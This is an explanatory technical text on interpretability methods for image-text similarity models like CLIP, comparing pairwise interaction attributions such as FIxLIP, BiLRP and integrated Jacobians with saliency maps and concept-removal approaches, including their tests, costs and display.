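$$\hat u(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

The method chooses the constant e₀, the individual terms e_i and the pairwise terms e_ij to minimize the average squared difference between û(M) and the true similarity u(M). LIME fits a similar model without the pairwise terms. FIxLIP's pairs can be two patches, two words, or a patch and a word.

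With enough masks, e_ij is the average of the four-score difference Δ_ij over random masks of the other parts. This average is the weighted Banzhaf interaction, the pairwise version of the Banzhaf value that underlies RISE. For the straight model, the fit gives 0.5 to the eyes-eyes and mouth-mouth pairs and zero to everything else.

Baniecki and colleagues also prove how to turn the fitted terms back into a saliency map. The value of part i is

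$$e_i+p\sum_{j\ne i}e_{ij}$$

In both invented models, each part has an individual term of zero and one interaction of 0.5, so its value is 0.5p. A saliency map adds up a part's interactions without showing which other parts they involve, so the two models have the same maps.

### The keep probability again

The same formula explains why the map of a car changed with p when the caption was "a bicycle". With the scores invented for that example, the individual terms are 0.4 for the wheels and 0.1 for the body, and their interaction is −0.4. The value of the wheels is therefore 0.4 − 0.4p and that of the body is 0.1 − 0.4p, so these three terms are enough to calculate every value in the earlier table and the map for any other p.

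The sign of an interaction also shows whether the classifier needs both parts or either one is enough. The interaction between the two Pomeranians is −0.8 because either dog is enough. It would be +0.8 if the classifier needed both dogs and 0 if each dog added 0.4.

If a model had no interactions among three or more parts, the fitted terms would be the same at every p. For real models the terms differ, and p determines which masked inputs the fit reproduces best. Baniecki and colleagues favour values above 0.5 because heavily masked inputs are off-distribution. In their deletion test, p = 0.7 worked better until half of the input was missing, and p = 0.3 worked better after that. A fit made at 0.7 also predicted the scores of sparser inputs much better than a fit made at 0.3 predicted those of fuller ones. But no single value suits every purpose. In a test of matching on a version of CLIP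 with smaller patches, p = 0.5 did best.

### How well does FIxLIP find the right matches?

That test of matching, an extended pointing game, used collages of four ImageNet photographs with a text naming one to four of the objects. An interaction counts as correct if it is positive between a word and its own photograph, or negative between a word and one of the other photographs. The score is the correct share of the total strength of all interactions between words and patches. These are the results for CLIP with 49 patches, averaged over 500 inputs:

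| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP, a white-box saliency map | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values, a black-box saliency map | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Jacobians, a white-box pairwise method | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

A saliency map highlights the same patches for every word. With four words, a highlighted patch is right for one and wrong for the other three, so the low scores in the last column result from using one map for all the words and don't mean that the maps marked unimportant patches. Of the two pairwise methods, FIxLIP did better with one object and the white-box method did better with several.

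The test also assumes that the model matches words with the right objects. SigLIP-2, a newer model, scored 0.89 to 0.90 with FIxLIP, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for a CLIP model of the same size. SigLIP-2 may score higher because it separates objects better or because FIxLIP explains it more accurately, and this test can't distinguish the two.

Baniecki and colleagues also ran insertion and deletion on 1,000 photographs with captions from COCO. FIxLIP beat the other kinds of method and found parts whose removal raised the similarity. In another test, they ranked randomly masked inputs by the similarity each explanation predicted and compared that ranking with the true one. The other methods reached a correlation of only about 0.5. FIxLIP has an advantage in both tests because it learns from the same kind of masked inputs. The 1,000 pairs were also those with the highest similarities, so the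 results provide little evidence about poor matches.

In one example, the strongest interaction links the word "doll" in the caption to a patch of the photograph showing the written word "dollar". Two separate maps could have marked both places, and a reader would probably have assumed the model had matched "doll" to a doll.

### The cost of a pairwise fit

Baniecki and colleagues used about 2.1 million similarities per explanation in their main comparisons. Embedding the masked images and captions separately, then comparing the embeddings, takes far fewer model runs. For example, 7,000 masked images and 300 masked captions give 2.1 million pairs from 7,300 runs. In their measurements, this made the model runs more than 20 times faster and the whole explanation about five times faster.

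However, the pairs are not independent, because each masked caption appears in thousands of them. Baniecki and colleagues prove bounds on the sampling variance of the quantity that the fit minimises. In this example, the bounds imply that the 2.1 million pairs are as informative as somewhere between about 290 and 2.1 million independent pairs.

Estimating an interaction also takes more masks than estimating the effect of a single part. At p = 0.5, the effect of one part is the difference between the average scores of two halves of the masks, while an interaction compares the averages of four quarters. For the same number of masks, the interaction's sampling error is twice as large, so reaching the same accuracy takes four times as many masks.

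The number of terms is also a problem. A CLIP model with 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens has 25,425 possible pairs. To reduce this number, Baniecki and colleagues either fit only the 5,880 pairs of a patch and a token, or keep the 72 parts with the largest individual effects, which form 2,556 pairs. The second option can miss the interactions that the method is meant to find. It would discard the button in the earlier example of two garments, because the button's effect was entirely an interaction. All their reported experiments together took about 16 days on a cluster with 16 A100 graphics processors, whereas a first-order method takes about a second per explanation.

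### Tables from inside the network

White-box methods can compute a table of pairs without masks. Like xSSAB and FGGB, they treat the similarity as a sum over the embedding's dimensions, but they trace each dimension back to both inputs and multiply the results.

BiLRP, which Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, does the tracing with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from an output number and divides it among the neurons of the layer below according to their contributions, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. With φ_m for dimension m of the embedding, the table is

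$$R_{ij}=\sum_m \mathrm{LRP}_i(\phi_m,x)\;\mathrm{LRP}_j(\phi_m,x')$$

For networks of a common type without constant offsets, the entries add up exactly to the similarity.

Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a network they had trained to count the matches between two sequences of six digits, so they knew which digits each score depended on. Among four white-box methods, BiLRP's tables came closest to the true matches. On photographs, BiLRP uncovered matches that a user might not expect. In one pair, the network matched a horse's muzzle with a sheep's head. In another, the similarity came from a small white calf at the side of one photograph rather than from the large animals in both.

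The tables also led to a testable prediction that the last layer of features in VGG-16 had lost information needed to recognise people. When faces were compared using that layer, the matches involved only the eyes or the nose, while an earlier layer matched more of the face. Simple classifiers built on each layer supported the prediction, with accuracy on LFW faces of 92% for the earlier layer and 75% for the last one.

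Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, use integrated Jacobians. A Jacobian is a table of how fast each number in the embedding changes with each input feature. They start from an uninformative reference, such as a black image, change it into the real input in 50 small steps and average the Jacobians along the way. With a and b for the inputs, r and r′ for their references, and J and J′ for the averaged Jacobians, each entry is

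$$A_{ij}=(a_i-r_i)\Bigl(\sum_k J_{ki}\,J'_{kj}\Bigr)(b_j-r'_j)$$

Apart from the error of using finite steps, the entries add up to

$$f(a,b)-f(r,b)-f(a,r')+f(r,r')$$

This is the same four-score difference, with whole inputs in place of single parts. It equals the similarity f(a, b) only if the references have a similarity near zero to everything. If the four scores were 0.30, 0.18, 0.15 and 0.14, the table would add up to 0.11 and leave out most of the 0.30. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023), an earlier version for text, avoids this by using a model built so that the reference terms are zero.

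In about 3,500 COCO photographs, Moeller and colleagues looked for the patch that interacted most strongly with the name of an object. For OpenAI's CLIP model, this patch lay inside the object's bounding box 79% of the time. The figure was 35% for InteractionLIME, an extension of LIME to pairs, which was also hardly better than a random order in an image deletion test. A pairwise model fitted from outside the network is therefore not always good enough, although Moeller and colleagues had to write their own version of InteractionLIME because the original code was unavailable.

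They also found that mismatched parts can lower a pair's similarity score. In photographs with two different objects, the interaction between a word and its own object was positive in 97% of cases, and the interaction between a word and the other object was negative in 66%. The remaining third would count as errors in FIxLIP's collage test. Some may be real confusions, since Moeller and colleagues often found positive interactions between objects that tend to appear together, for example in bathrooms or on tennis courts.

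To save computation, the white-box methods trace the similarity back only to the second-last layer, not to the pixels. By that stage, the network has mixed information from different patches, so an entry for one patch may partly reflect another. FIxLIP avoids this ambiguity by masking the input itself. White-box methods also depend more on the architecture. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) reports that MaskCLIP, which relies on the features of CLIP's last layer, gave uninterpretable results for a model with two billion parameters, much larger than the one its developers had tested it on.

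With the caption fixed, the similarity from a model like CLIP is an ordinary score. A first-order method such as integrated gradients can then explain which image patches affect the score, but not which words they matched. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026), which uses integrated Jacobians to predict where people look, therefore overstates this limitation when it argues that ordinary integrated gradients are not applicable to such models.

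### Removing concepts instead of pixels

Like a saliency map, a table of pairs shows locations, not features, so it doesn't show whether the model matched a shirt's stripes or its colour. Roberts and colleagues give this as one reason to alter embeddings instead of pixels. They also argue that masked images are off-distribution and that a mask meant for one feature often hides others in the same place.

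Their method first trains a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of many images. This is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions v₁, v₂ and so on, so that a sum of a few of them approximates each embedding. Each direction is a concept, and people interpret it by looking at the image crops that activate it most. To remove concept k from an embedding a, the method subtracts the concept's direction multiplied by its strength u_k in that image:

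$$a^{(-k)}=a-u_k v_k$$

The method measures a concept's importance by removing it from one image at a time and adding the two drops in similarity. For a striped shirt and a striped blouse, the most important concept was one that Roberts and colleagues identified as stripes, and the neckline was also among the top five.

They compared this with pixel masking on collages of four small pictures, where they could remove one picture cleanly. Removing concepts kept the altered embeddings closer to those of real images on all six networks, with distances between 0.65 and 1.08, compared with 1.06 to 1.39 for the best of six pixel fills. But a smaller change also keeps an embedding closer to real ones, so this alone doesn't establish that removing a concept is the better experiment. Nobody knows what image, if any, would produce an embedding with a concept removed.

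Roberts and colleagues also trained a linear regression to predict the similarity of a pair from its 1,500 concept importances. It explained 94% of the variance for cosine similarity, compared with 73% for a version that blurred pixels. But they prove that if the similarity is a dot product and the dictionary reproduces the embeddings exactly, the importances add up to twice the similarity. Accurate predictions may therefore mainly show that the dictionary reproduces the embeddings well, even if some concepts are hard to interpret.

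A list of concepts has the same limit as a separate map. Removing the concepts one at a time doesn't show which concept in the other image each one matched, because the directions for different concepts can overlap. The method also needs the embeddings, which Amazon's face service doesn't return. A concept missing from the dictionary can't appear in the explanation.

### Reading a table of pairs

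A saliency map has one number for each part of an input, while a pairwise table has one for each pair of parts, with one part from each input. Two images with 49 patches each have 2,401 pairs, and two with 196 patches each have 38,416. Such a table is too large to read directly, and it grows much faster than a map as the grid gets finer.

The usual solution is to show one row at a time. The user selects a word, and a heat map shows how strongly each patch interacts with it. In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, selecting a patch with a small bird beside an elephant highlights the words "white" and "bird". A program can also add up the entries for all the patches of an object or all the tokens of a phrase. This gives a small table of objects and phrases, but the user has to decide in advance which patches and tokens to group.

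Another solution is to draw lines between the strongest pairs. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), which applies BiLRP to image models, combines pixels into patches and leaves out entries close to zero. The drawing is easy to read but can mislead if the similarity is spread over many weak matches. Suppose ten of the 2,401 entries are 0.01 each and the rest are 0.0003 each. The ten entries drawn as lines contribute 0.10 to the similarity, and the omitted entries contribute 0.72. Printing the share of the similarity that the lines represent would warn the reader. Baniecki and colleagues leave to future research how well people can use their displays.

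Modeling interactions between pairs may not be enough either. For a photograph of a clock, Baniecki and colleagues found a strong interaction between two patches that show parts of the written word "town", and another with the word "town" in the caption. They suspect that all three parts act together, which a pairwise fit can't represent. Including every group of three would add about 1.9 million terms for an image with 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens.
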